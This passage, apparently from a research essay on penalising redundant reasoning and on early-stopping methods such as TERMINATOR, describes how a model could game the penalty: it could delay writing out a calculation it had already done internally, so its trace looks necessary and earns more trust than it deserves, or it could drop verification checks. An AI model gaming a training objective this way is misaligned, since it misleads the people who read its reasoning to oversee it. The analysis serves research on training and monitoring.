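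| Leaving out all checks | Usually falls | Improves |

The last two rows show how a model could satisfy the second objective without reasoning better. If it delayed writing out the calculation, more of the text would look necessary, even if the model had computed the answer internally much earlier. A reader would see no apparent padding and might trust the trace more than it deserves.

Leaving out checks is the greater risk to accuracy. The penalty applies only to checks made after the answer is correct. But the model isn't told which of its answers are correct, so it may learn to check all of them less. In the earlier example of 1,000 traces, accuracy would fall from 99% to 95% if the model stopped checking altogether.

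Evidence from stopping methods suggests that the first appearance of an answer is a risky training target. In one of Settle's training traces, the forced answer reached the correct 107 at token 1,235, changed to 106, and settled on 107 only at token 1,573. TERMINATOR, which Brown and colleagues say was trained on the positions where an answer first appears, did badly in the audit. Nguyen and colleagues retrained it for each model, and it lowered gpt-oss-20b's score on the mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks from 82.4% to 45.0%, mostly by stopping the model too early.

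TERMINATOR stops a model's reasoning from outside, so its failure doesn't show that training a model to write less would have the same effect. Counting how many wrong first answers a model corrects before and after such training would test this more directly.
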